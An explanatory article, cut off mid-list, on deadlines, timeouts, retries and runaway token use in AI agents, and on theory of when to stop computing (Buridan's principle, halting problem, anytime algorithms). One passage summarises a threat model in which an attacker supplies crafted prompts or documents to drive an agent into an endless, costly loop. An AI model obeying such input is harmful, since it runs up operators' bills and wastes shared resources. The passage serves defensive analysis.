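# AI systems that run out of time: stalling, repeated work, runaway resource use and limits on computing

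## What happens when a system runs out of time before it decides

Programs that plan, search or reason usually have limited time. A route planner has to produce its routes before the vans leave the depot, and a software agent handling a customer's request has to reply before the customer goes elsewhere. A program's *time budget* is the time, or the amount of computing counted as time, that it has to reach a decision. The budget ends at a *deadline*, after which an answer is worth less or nothing. A program that reaches the deadline undecided may return nothing, begin the same work again, or keep using processors, memory and money. A loop with a missing limit is enough to cause these failures, even without hostile intent or a wish for resources.

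Google's *Configure timeouts and deadlines*, written for customers of its route-planning service, recommends a time limit of ten seconds for a request with 9 to 32 shipments and vehicles and loose delivery windows. For several thousand with tight constraints, it recommends 900 seconds. These are rules of thumb based on size. A particular set of deliveries may need more than ten seconds, and nobody can tell until the time has run out.

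Engineers often enforce a budget with a *timeout*, a rule that abandons an operation after a set time, even if it was close to finishing. In the manual for gRPC, a common system for calls between programs, *Deadlines* distinguishes a timeout, which is a duration such as two seconds, from a deadline, which is a point in time such as 13:00:02.

### Five outcomes at the deadline

When the ten seconds run out, the planner may already have a usable answer, a set of routes that delivers everything, though not by the shortest way. Google's routing solver, a program library for the same kind of problem, returns one status code when it has found a solution that more time would improve. It returns another when it reaches the time limit before finding any solution, which does not show whether a workable route exists. Computer scientists use the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that has a usable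 answer whenever someone interrupts it, and a better one the longer it runs.

If no usable answer arrives, the system may carry out a *fallback action* chosen in advance. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied language models that accept or reject samples in a simulated automated laboratory. The laboratory acts on the model's answer if it is valid and arrives in time, and otherwise rejects the sample. In one case, the measurements made it about 99.98% certain that the sample was good. The model's fast mode wrongly rejected the sample, and its slower reasoning mode accepted it. With a 2.1-second limit, the acceptance came too late and the laboratory threw the sample away, but with a 60-second limit the laboratory kept it.

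Control engineers have long had to choose what a system does by default when it runs out of time. When a controller misses its deadline, the motor or valve can hold the previous command or drop to zero, the two options in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021). Holding the previous command is often fine for a single miss, but *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) warns that frequent or consecutive misses may make the whole system unstable. Another default is to wait. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on games and web tasks that keep moving while the model works, and their software substitutes "wait" whenever the model's output ends without a valid action. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses the term "failure by inaction" for what can follow, such as when a car is still reasoning in its lane and another car hits it.

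With no deadline and no fallback action, a system can *stall*, holding its place or its resources without producing a decision. For example, gRPC sets no deadline by default, so a program that uses it to call another may wait effectively forever for a reply.

Another common outcome is a *retry*, a new attempt at an operation that failed or timed out. Retries are popular because they often work. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that failures in large systems are mostly partial or brief, so the same request sent again has a good chance of succeeding.

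The last possibility is that the work continues after the deadline. Microsoft's gRPC documentation describes a caller that aborts immediately while the call keeps running on the server, unless the programmer has written code to detect the cancellation and stop. Engineers sometimes allow an overrun deliberately. Under the strategy that control theorists call Skip-Next, a late job may continue into the next period, whereas under Kill it ends immediately. *OR Tools taking forever to solve VRP* (2021), a forum thread about Google's solver, describes an unwanted overrun. A user with 875 stops and about 200 vehicles reported that a 300-second limit had no effect. One reply offered a plausible guess about this case, from memory, that the solver may check the time only when it finds a solution, so a search that never found one would never reach the check.

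### From one late job to a shortage

When a system misses a deadline, it gives no answer and loses its partial work unless someone arranged to save it. Work that continues past the deadline is usually wasted too. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the example of a request with a ten-second deadline that spends 11 seconds in a queue. The caller has already stopped waiting, so anything the server then does for that request is of no use.

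A request may stay open on one server after the server that sent it has stopped waiting. In another of the handbook's examples, server A allows server B ten seconds. B takes eight seconds to start and then passes part of the job to server C with a fixed limit of 20 seconds. C takes the request off its queue five seconds later. By then 13 seconds have passed and A has stopped waiting, but C can keep working for another 15 seconds on an answer that nobody will read. A program waiting for a reply also ties up memory, threads and network connections.

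After a timeout, the caller sends the same input again. Suppose a database is overloaded and three layers of software above it each retry three times. One user click can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because each one uses more of the server's time to improve one caller's chances. Retries do little harm when failures are rare, but they add to the overload when overload caused the failure.

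Late tasks hold resources that other tasks need, so a small share of late tasks can quickly cause a much larger share of failures. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads, each able to handle one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests hang until a deadline of 100 seconds, 50 hanging requests arrive every second and each occupies a thread for 100 seconds, which would take 5,000 threads. The healthy requests need another 95. The service has only 1,000 of the 5,095 threads it needs, so it handles 19.6% of its requests and fails the other 80.4%.

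Language models share hardware in the same way. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but the share of reasoning-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An operator watching only total output would have seen an improvement. In the extreme case, called *congestive collapse*, a system spends all its time on work that expires before it is finished.

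### A 12-second job with a 10-second timeout

A job needs 12 seconds, but a timeout stops it at 10 and the system submits it again. The job starts from zero each time and is deterministic, meaning that the same input leads through the same steps, so every attempt stops two seconds short. A hundred retries use 1,000 seconds of computing and finish nothing. This is *reprocessing*, or repeating work that was already done. If nothing inside the system ends the retries, it is also *runaway consumption*, meaning resource use that keeps growing without progress until someone outside steps in.

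If the job writes a checkpoint, a record from which it can resume, at the ten-second mark, the second attempt has only two seconds of work left. The job then finishes after 12 seconds of work, plus the time spent saving and loading. In general, under a fixed timeout *t*, a job of length *T* that saves its progress before each cutoff finishes on attempt number *T*/*t*, rounded up, while a job without checkpoints finishes on the first attempt or never. A longer timeout would also work, and an operator who does not know that the job needs 12 seconds can reach one by doubling the timeout after each failure. Without checkpoints, the first attempt wastes 10 seconds, the second has 20 available, and the job finishes after 22 seconds in total.

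The example's assumptions often don't hold in real systems. A job that took 12 seconds on a busy machine may take nine on a quiet one, in which case a plain retry succeeds. If the program makes random choices as it searches, a *restart* with new choices may finish in time. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of finishing within the limit, the program needs four attempts on average. The first question about a retry is therefore whether anything will be different this time.

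Saving progress partway through is harder for an agent than for a calculation. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten agent applications and found runs lasting from seconds to several hours. They conclude that starting again after each failure becomes impractical, and that serving systems need efficient ways to save and resume a session. But the saved state has to include changed files and installed software, and it has to account for actions in the outside world. If the agent sent an email just before the timeout, for example, it may send it again when it retries.

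### How language models and agents spend a budget

A language model's budget is usually set in *tokens*, the units of text that the model reads and writes and the provider bills for. Each token is roughly a short word or part of a word. Tokens can stand in for time because the model writes them one after another. Tang and colleagues convert at 64 tokens per second, a rate they describe as broadly consistent with practice, so ten seconds corresponds to 640 tokens.

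A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long working-out before its answer. According to OpenAI's guide to its own reasoning models, the working-out can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The customer cannot see these tokens but pays for them as output. A token limit caps the working-out and the visible answer together. If the model reaches the limit, the response is marked "incomplete". This can happen before the model writes any of the visible answer, and the customer still pays for the input and the working-out. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, which would take about six and a half minutes to generate at 64 tokens per second.

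A response that hits its length limit has the same problem as the 12-second job. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises the developer to raise the limit, which is like setting a longer timeout, or to continue the response, which is like resuming from a checkpoint. Sending the same request with the same limit is like retrying the job from zero, though it is slightly more likely to work because the length of a model's reasoning can vary from run to run.

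An *agent* adds a loop in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out by calling a tool such as a web search, and the model reads the result and chooses again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as running until the task is complete or some bound stops it, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget. The model keeps nothing between requests, as OpenAI's guide to conversations explains, so the application has to supply the earlier messages each time. OpenAI offers a shortcut that links a new request to the previous response, but still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain.

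The cost of this is easy to underestimate. Let the first prompt be 2,000 tokens and let each step add 1,000, made up of the model's reply and the tool's result. Step *k* then sends 1,000 × (*k* + 1) tokens, and *n* steps together send

500*n*² + 1,500*n* tokens.

| Steps | Input at the last step | Cumulative input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 |
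| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 |
| 200 | 201,000 | 20,300,000 |

After 100 steps, the agent has sent 5.15 million tokens of input, only 101,000 of them new. Doubling the number of steps to 200 almost quadruples the total. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports the same pattern in single agents that receive the full history at every turn, with the prompt growing linearly and the running total quadratically.

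An application can limit this growth by sending a summary of fixed size instead of the full record, so that the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares the two for turns of 500 tokens and a fixed context of 4,000, and finds that the full history uses about 6 times as many tokens at 100 turns and 13 times as many at 200. Providers can also cache the unchanged part of the prompt to avoid recomputing it. Chang and colleagues found cache hit rates of up to 99% in an application that only adds to the end of its history, but 1% or lower in one that rearranges its context at each turn. The cache for a single coding session could, however, occupy 11 gigabytes of graphics memory.

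All this makes a sensible limit hard to choose. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving every agent separate budgets for tokens, calls, time and money, with an illustrative token budget of 100,000. The agent in the example above exceeds that budget on step 13, though someone who thinks of a step as 1,000 tokens might expect it to last about 100 steps. Token use can also differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, according to earlier work cited in *TokenCast* (2026), so a limit that suits the typical run may cut off a long but healthy one. A token limit also does not cover what tools use. In one research agent that Chang and colleagues measured, running experiments took 90% of the time, and charges for the rented computing environment made up over 99% of the estimated cost. A *resource cap*, meaning a limit enforced by something other than the model's own judgement,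 has to cover the resource that the agent actually uses up.

### Malfunction, attack and objective

A rising bill can have three quite different causes, and it looks much the same whichever is responsible. The simplest is malfunction. Hou and colleagues found a loop in an open-source project, bisheng, that keeps calling the model as long as its replies ask for another web search. Each pass makes the message history longer. The code sets no maximum number of calls and no timeout, so whether the loop ends depends on what the model writes.

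An attacker can exploit the same defect to trigger the loop deliberately. In Hou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot change the code but can supply a prompt, document or web address crafted to make the agent repeat itself.

The remaining cause is an objective that rewards more computing. Google's route service has a harmless example. One search mode stops at the first good solution, while another, named CONSUME_ALL_AVAILABLE_TIME, keeps looking for better routes until the time is up, unless it finds an optimal one early. The longer search involves no fault or attack, because the customer asked for it, and the time limit contains it. Training could in principle build a similar tendency into a model without anyone asking for it, if longer work earned higher scores, but a long run alone is not evidence of that.

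Comparing overruns under different conditions helps tell the causes apart. If the overrun persists on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with, an attack is unlikely. If it shrinks once extra computing stops improving the score, the objective was probably driving it, whereas a loop with no exit will repeat just as often regardless of the score. The causes can also combine, since an attacker who wants to run up a bill will first look for a missing limit.

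## Proofs that some decisions have no guaranteed finishing time

An engineer can add a missing time limit, but for some decisions nobody can guarantee an answer before time runs out. This is true of physical devices that must choose between separate options based on a smoothly varying input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is also true of computer programs in general, and his result matters more for most AI software.

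### A donkey between two bales

In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, named after the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport turned the puzzle into a proof in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), which he revised and published in 2012.

One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the donkey starts at *x*, on the line between them. Its position after time *t* is *A*ₜ(*x*). A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that *A*ₜ(*x*) is continuous in *x*, which means that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the position at time *t*. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must pass through every value in between. So for every *t*, even one long enough for the donkey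 to starve, there is a range of starting points that leave it between the bales. Lamport's general principle is that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input has a continuous range of values.

In a simple model, the donkey drifts toward the nearer bale, and its distance from the midpoint grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in each period of length τ. The range of starting points that leave it undecided at time *t* then has width exp(−*t*/τ) around the midpoint. This width never reaches zero, but it shrinks so quickly that nobody could deliberately place a real donkey within the range, which is why real donkeys don't starve this way.

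But a few seconds of indecision can be fatal at a railway crossing. In Lamport's example, a driver stops at the sign and crosses when it seems safe. The train reaches the crossing at time 0, and the car reaches the sign at time *x*. A car that arrives long before the train is across the track at time 0, and one that arrives after the train is still on the near side. Because the car's position at time 0 varies continuously with *x*, some arrival times in between put it on the track. A cautious driver hesitates only when crossing and waiting would both have been safe. Lamport could not say whether such accidents happen once in an eon or once a year, since investigators are unlikely to look for a cause they have never considered.

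If a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road is able to stop, they can slow down smoothly and never hit it, but they may then stay stopped in front of it without choosing a side.

### Attempts to escape

The most common suggestion, a special rule for hard cases such as stopping whenever it is unclear whether crossing is safe, only replaces one decision with another. The driver then has to decide whether the case is unclear, and some arrival times lie on the border between clear and unclear. Always waiting for the train would work because it removes the decision, but drivers would have to wait even if the train was an hour away.

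Random noise does not remove the problem either. Tiny vibrations soon knock a ball off a knife edge, so no one can deliberately keep it balanced there. But if the ball starts in a random position, the vibrations are as likely to keep it up as to knock it down. Noise changes which starting points lead to a long delay and makes them impossible to predict, but some still exist.

Electronic engineers doubted that an argument from continuity could apply to a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, because it has only two stable states. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper they first wrote in 1976, answer by considering the whole output over time instead of just the final state. Suppose a device should send a positive pulse if signal *a* arrives before signal *b*, and a negative pulse if *b* arrives first. As the arrival times get closer, the positive pulse can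 come later. Over any fixed period, a pulse that comes late enough is the same as no pulse. The output can therefore change smoothly from a positive pulse to no pulse, where the device hangs forever, and then to a negative pulse. If every pulse had to come by a fixed time, the output could not change smoothly from positive to negative. But the inputs do change smoothly from "*a* first" to "*b* first", so some of them must produce no pulse by that time.

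### Objections to the continuity assumption

Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, accepted this conclusion but objected to the way many people reached it. An arbiter is a device that decides which of two signals came first. Branicky argued that the continuity of a real device must be proved, because some reasonable mathematical models that mix discrete and continuous quantities allow a perfectly reliable arbiter. His own proof assumes that the device behaves repeatably and that its parts have finite gain, meaning they can amplify a small difference only by a limited factor. Under these assumptions, even the best device needs time that grows as ln(1/ε) when the signals are ε seconds apart. Making the gap a thousand times smaller therefore adds only a fixed delay. Branicky also showed that a third output meaning "I don't know" does not help.

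Anderson and Gouda (1991), in *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon*, challenged the idea that continuity is the cause. They found that a discrete model of circuits, under very mild restrictions, also rules out a perfectly reliable arbiter. If they are right, the usual explanation is incomplete, but the conclusion is stronger because it no longer depends on continuity alone.

The principle is less certain for physical systems in general. Lamport and Palais knew of no general proof for devices described by partial differential equations, and Lamport had no general argument covering every quantum device. He analysed one quantum device that measures an electron's spin as either "up" or "down", and found that the electron could fly between the two detectors and miss both. Experiments cannot settle the matter, since an arbiter that has not decided within a week might still always decide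 within a year. Engineers can safely conclude that a decision may occasionally take much longer than usual. According to Lamport, a well-designed test circuit can make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

The principle also has consequences for philosophy, where the donkey traditionally appeared in debates about free will. If people are continuous mechanisms too, nobody can be certain of deciding within any given time. This might excuse some failures to act, such as not answering a question before the next one comes, but it would not excuse actions in the same way.

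### How computer circuits cope

The arbiter problem arises in a computer whenever a device such as a keyboard signals that it has input. The device sets a flag, and the computer checks the flag before each instruction. It makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later. On the flag, 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", but if the computer reads it while the voltage is changing, it may get 2.5 volts. Some parts of the circuit may then read a 0 and others a 1.

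Engineers call this undecided condition metastability. Computer designers knew about the problem in the 1950s, forgot it and rediscovered it in the early 1970s. Bund, Lenzen and Medina (2026) write in *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect metastability with certainty.

The usual remedy is a synchronizer, a circuit that waits before passing the signal on. As with the donkey, if a circuit is metastable at time 0, the chance that it is still metastable at time *t* is exp(−*t*/τ), where τ is now a property of the circuit. The chance is about 1 in 22,000 after 10τ and about 1 in 485 million after 20τ.

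*Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) gives the example of a circuit running at a billion cycles per second, at low voltage and high temperature, where τ is a tenth of a nanosecond. If the synchronizer waits one nanosecond, or 10τ, it fails every minute or two on average. With two nanoseconds it fails about once a month, and with three it fails less than once in 1,000 years. Design mistakes can undo this protection. In a spacecraft Ginosar describes, two synchronizers read the same signal and settled on different values, which switched on too many units at once and burned out the power supply in tests before launch.

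A computer could instead wait as long as necessary before starting its next instruction. The average delay would be small, but Lamport points out that if a faulty component lost the one pulse that signals the decision, the whole machine would hang. Some circuits avoid waiting by limiting how far the uncertainty spreads. In *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016) use a number code in which neighbouring values differ by a single bit, so an undecided bit leaves the value uncertain by only one. Their clock-adjustment design turns the result back into a continuous control signal, so the circuit never has to settle that bit.

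### Why a program can still stop at step *N*

Under Lamport's principle, most decisions can still be fast, and a digital program can still keep a deadline. A clocked computer normally reads a bit only when its voltage is clearly in the range for 0 or the range for 1. The proof then does not apply, because there is no smooth path between the inputs. To meet a deadline, a program can compare two options for *N* steps and then choose whichever is ahead, or the first if they are equal.

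Agent loops can have the same guarantee. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that a loop stops within a set number of rounds on any input if a counter goes up by one each round and the loop always stops when the counter reaches the limit. Hou and colleagues note that the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has such a limit, called max_turns. A budget that never refills can also serve as the counter. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if every step uses at least a minimum amount of the budget, the number of steps is at most the budget divided by that minimum. For example, an agent that has 100,000 tokens and uses at least 500 per step can take at most 200 steps.

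A limit on rounds works only if each round finishes. If a tool call hangs in round 7, the counter never reaches 8, so the program also needs a timeout that can interrupt a round. The arbiter problem comes up again only when the computer reads a continuous signal or one not synchronised with its clock. For example, if a reply arrives from the network just as the deadline passes, a circuit has to decide which came first, but a good synchroniser makes the risk of it taking too long negligible.

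A language model that goes back and forth between two equally good answers is not an example of Lamport's principle, because the model runs on digital values and a simple rule can break a tie.

### Turing's halting result

Turing's result applies even to a perfect digital computer. It concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Christopher Strachey recalls in *An impossible program* (Strachey, 1965) that Turing once gave him a proof aloud in a railway carriage. The argument goes as follows:

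1. Suppose someone has written a tester that takes any program and always returns a correct answer, either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a new program, *P*, that runs the tester on *P* itself.
3. If the tester returns "stops", *P* enters an endless loop. If the tester returns "runs forever", *P* stops immediately.
4. Either way, the tester is wrong about *P*. So no such tester can exist.

In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) used a computer program to check a version of the proof.

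As a result, no general test can distinguish a slow search from an endless one. A search that has run for an hour may be a minute from finishing or may never finish. Whoever sets its time limit doesn't know which, and can only weigh the extra computing against what it might gain.

For many individual programs, it is easier to determine whether they will stop. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 tasks from a software verification competition. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying programs that always stop and 0.97 at identifying those that can run forever. But when it correctly identified a program that can run forever, only 41% of its proofs passed an automatic check. The competition's conventional verification tools needed a timeout, set at 15 minutes of processor time.

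### Catching a program that repeats itself

Turing's result assumes unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, where a state is everything inside the program that affects its next step. If the program is also deterministic and receives no outside input, the same state always leads to the same next state, so once a state recurs, the program repeats the same cycle forever.

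A monitor can detect a cycle by running two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other. If the program is in a cycle, both copies are eventually in the same state at the same moment. This can take far too long to be useful. A program that only counts through every value of a 64-bit number, at a billion values per second, takes about 585 years to return to its first state.

The test never works for an agent that keeps its full history, because the history grows with every round. Suppose an agent makes the same failed web search at steps 40 and 41. Its history at step 41 contains one more failure, so the two states differ. The difference could matter, because the extra failure might lead the model to try something else.

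If the application keeps only a fixed number of recent tokens, the same stored text can appear again. A repeat proves an endless loop only if the model's choices are deterministic and the tools keep returning the same results. In practice, a monitor has to look for similar actions and accept some mistakes. A rule that stops an agent after five identical tool calls would catch the failed search, but it would also stop an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished.

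## The theory of when to stop computing

A rule against repeated actions can end some loops, but it does not determine how long a program should run while it is still making progress. A route planner that runs for another minute may find better routes, but the vans may then leave late. The economist Herbert Simon was an early advocate of taking such drawbacks into account. As Hansen and Zilberstein recount in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), he described the overall problem as finding "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". Simon mostly studied a simpler method, satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a preset standard.

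In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good named the more demanding ideal "type II rationality". It means maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Good applied the idea to chess, where ignoring that time is hopeless. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a chess program built to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

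Computer scientists turned these ideas into working methods in the late 1980s. Eric Horvitz, who worked on medical decisions, called his version flexible computation. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he argued that a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis that delays treatment.

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" at about the same time. They studied programs that must respond to several predicted events, each with its own deadline, and divide their planning time among them. One of their methods works backwards from the last deadline and gives each small slice of time to the event whose response it would improve most. The method assumes that the time of each event is known in advance and that the response to one event does not affect the others.

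### Anytime and contract algorithms

Garvey and Lesser (1993), in *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simple anytime algorithm for the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program quickly builds an initial tour and stores it. It then picks two links of the tour at random, checks whether exchanging them would shorten the tour, and if so stores the new tour. Whenever someone interrupts the program, it returns the stored tour.

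A *performance profile* gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer for each running time. Engineers usually build one by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Because quality varies between runs, a fuller profile gives the probability of each level of quality. For example, when Shlomo Zilberstein stopped the travelling-salesman program after two seconds, the tours fell into three bands of quality, with probabilities of 44%, 48% and 8%.

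In a 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein listed seven properties that an anytime algorithm should ideally have:

- Quality is measurable, so that someone can determine exactly how good an answer is.
- Quality is recognisable, so that the program can judge it cheaply during the run.
- Quality never falls as the running time increases.
- The same amount of time gives similar quality on similar problems.
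- Returns diminish, so that early seconds improve the answer more than later ones.
- The algorithm gives some answer whenever it is interrupted.
- The algorithm can pause and resume with little extra work.

Few programs have all seven. Judging quality during the run is often difficult, because a tour of 250 kilometres could be the best possible for one set of cities and terrible for another. Hansen and Zilberstein note that quality often means the ratio between the current answer and the best one, which the program can't calculate until it has solved the problem. Some programs use a proven limit on the error instead.

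A *contract algorithm* must be given its running time in advance and may have no usable result until that time is up. Given ten seconds, it might use a coarse grid for its calculations, and given ten minutes, a fine one. If someone interrupts the ten-minute run after nine minutes, the fine grid may be only partly filled in. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) say in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are nevertheless often easier to design and maintain because they use simpler data structures.

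Knowing the total time also helps when a system has several parts. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes a repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then plans the repair. Suppose the quality of the diagnosis after *x* seconds is 1 − exp(−*x*), the quality of the plan after *y* seconds is 1 − exp(−*y*/5), and the overall quality is their sum. With ten seconds in total, the best split is about three seconds for the diagnosis and seven for the plan, because a little more time would then improve either part by the same amount. No single split is right if the deadline might come at any time.

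### Turning one kind into the other

Stuart Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 that any contract algorithm can become an anytime algorithm. The program runs the contract algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it for 2 units, then 4, then 8 and so on. Whenever someone interrupts the program, it returns the result of the longest completed run.

The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because the program has spent the time but does not yet have the result.

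| Current run | Time when it ends | Longest run already finished | Time divided by finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |
| 64 | 127 | 32 | 3.97 |

In general, a run of length 2ᵏ ends at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and the run before it had length 2ᵏ⁻¹. Dividing the end time by the length of the earlier run gives 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. In the worst case, the interruption comes just before a run ends. About half the time has then gone to the unfinished run, a quarter to the run that supplied the answer, and a quarter to all the shorter runs before it. If the interruption comes just after a run ends, the answer comes from a run about half as long as the total time.

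This factor of four is called the acceleration ratio, because a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss. According to *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021), making each run *b* times as long as the last gives a ratio of at most *b*²/(*b* − 1). This limit is lowest, at 4, when each run is twice as long as the last, and rises to 4.5 when *b* is 1.5 or 3. Slower growth wastes time on too many early runs, and faster growth risks losing a very long unfinished run.

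Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 1999 that no schedule on a single processor can achieve a ratio below four. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of four. Bernstein and colleagues found that the best ratio falls to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.9 with four.

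The guarantee covers the worst case when nothing is known about the deadline. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) starts from this setting. An engineer with a rough idea of the deadline can do better by stretching all the runs in the same proportion, so that one ends just before the expected time. The answer then comes from a run half as long as the time available if the guess is right, and the factor of four still applies if it is wrong.

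The factor applies to the length of the run, so its effect on the answer depends on the performance profile. If an algorithm's returns diminish quickly, a run a quarter as long may give an answer that is almost as good. But if the algorithm needs at least 12 seconds to produce anything, doubling from one second gives no answer until the 16-second run ends, 31 seconds after the start. Doubling also cannot help a job that never finishes.

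### The value of another second

If there is no fixed deadline but waiting makes the outcome worse, the program also has to choose when to stop. Russell and Eric Wefald proposed judging each piece of computing by its effect on the decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing needed to achieve it. When no further computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. Reasoning about whether and how to go on reasoning is called *metareasoning*.

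Suppose a driver can take route A, which always takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes either 25 or 45 minutes with equal probability. Route B averages 35 minutes, so the driver should take A unless they learn more. A program could work out the exact time for B. If B takes 25 minutes, the driver switches and saves five minutes, and if it takes 45, they take A as before. The calculation saves 2.5 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it delays the driver by one minute but not if it delays them by three.

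If B took either 31 or 45 minutes, the calculation would be useless, because the driver would take A whatever the result. For the same reason, Buridan's donkey gains nothing by comparing two equal bales for longer. If waiting has any disadvantage, the donkey has a reason to pick one immediately, although Lamport's principle still limits how reliably a physical device can do so.

For an anytime algorithm, the program can compare the gain from a little more time with its cost. Suppose the quality of an answer after *t* seconds is 1 − exp(−*t*/5), on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1, and each second costs 0.02. The net value is then

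1 − exp(−*t*/5) − 0.02*t*.

Quality rises at a rate of 0.2 × exp(−*t*/5) per second. The program should stop when this rate falls to 0.02, which happens when exp(−*t*/5) = 0.1. The best stopping time is therefore 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5 seconds, when the quality is 0.9 and the net value is 0.67. Stopping at five seconds gives a net value of 0.53, and stopping at 20 seconds gives 0.58. At 50 seconds, the answer is almost perfect, but the penalty for waiting has reduced its net value to about zero.

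The time already spent should not affect the decision to stop. A program that has run for 20 seconds can't recover them, so it should stop if the benefit of running for another second is worth less than the time and resources it would use.

In practice, it can be hard to determine how much is lost by computing for another second. Zilberstein distinguishes the resources a computation uses from the harm done when the world changes and makes its result less relevant. The cost of electricity is fairly steady, but a robot's plan may lose most of its value the moment someone closes a door. *Learning to select computations* gives every computation the same fixed penalty, which simplifies the mathematics but does not cover cases like the robot's.

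### Procedures with no partial answer

The comparison can fail badly for a contract algorithm. Suppose a job needs 12 seconds and produces an answer worth 1 at the end, but nothing before then. If each second subtracts 0.02 from that value, the whole run is worth 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. But a program that looks only one second ahead finds a loss of 0.02 and no improvement, so it never starts the job. If it had the running time, it could compare the answer's value with the loss over the whole run and continue.

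If the running time is unknown, the decision to continue depends on the chance of finishing soon. Suppose the answer is worth 1 and the job always has a 5% chance of finishing in the next second, however long it has run. Another second has an expected gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.02, so continuing is always worthwhile. After 60 seconds the losses total 1.2, more than the answer is worth, but the next second still has the same expected gain. A long run can therefore result from sensible decisions and bad luck.

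Now suppose there was a 10% chance at the start that the job was stuck in an endless loop. Each second without an answer makes this more likely, because healthy jobs tend to finish and stuck ones never do. After 51 seconds, the probability that the job is stuck has risen to about 60%, and the chance of an answer in the next second has fallen to just under 2%, so the program should stop. This calculation gives a timeout of 51 seconds without testing whether the program would have halted. However, the timeout is only as reliable as the assumed probabilities, and an engineer may know very little about how often a new program gets stuck.

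### Monitoring progress during a run

A program can set its running time before it starts, which works well if its progress is predictable. Hansen and Zilberstein consider the case where progress is unpredictable, and the program has to check it during the run and decide again when to stop.

The simplest rule compares stopping now with continuing for exactly one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this rule gives the best possible result if checking takes negligible time, the expected improvement never grows as the answer gets better, and the penalty for each further second never falls. Under these conditions, once the expected improvement from another second no longer outweighs the penalty, it won't do so later either. The exponential example above meets these conditions.

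Many algorithms improve their answers in jumps. Suppose the current answer has quality 0.5, and each second of delay reduces its value by 0.05. The next second will not improve the answer, but the second after that has an even chance of raising its quality to 0.9. The one-step rule stops here, because the next second alone brings a certain loss of 0.05. Over two seconds, the expected gain is 0.2 and the loss from delay is 0.1, so continuing is better. Horvitz and Breese found a real case in a program for calculating probabilities, where the expected improvement was flat at first and substantial later.

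Hansen and Zilberstein avoid this mistake by working backwards from the maximum running time:

1. They build a table showing how likely an answer of a given quality is to reach each higher quality after a further period.
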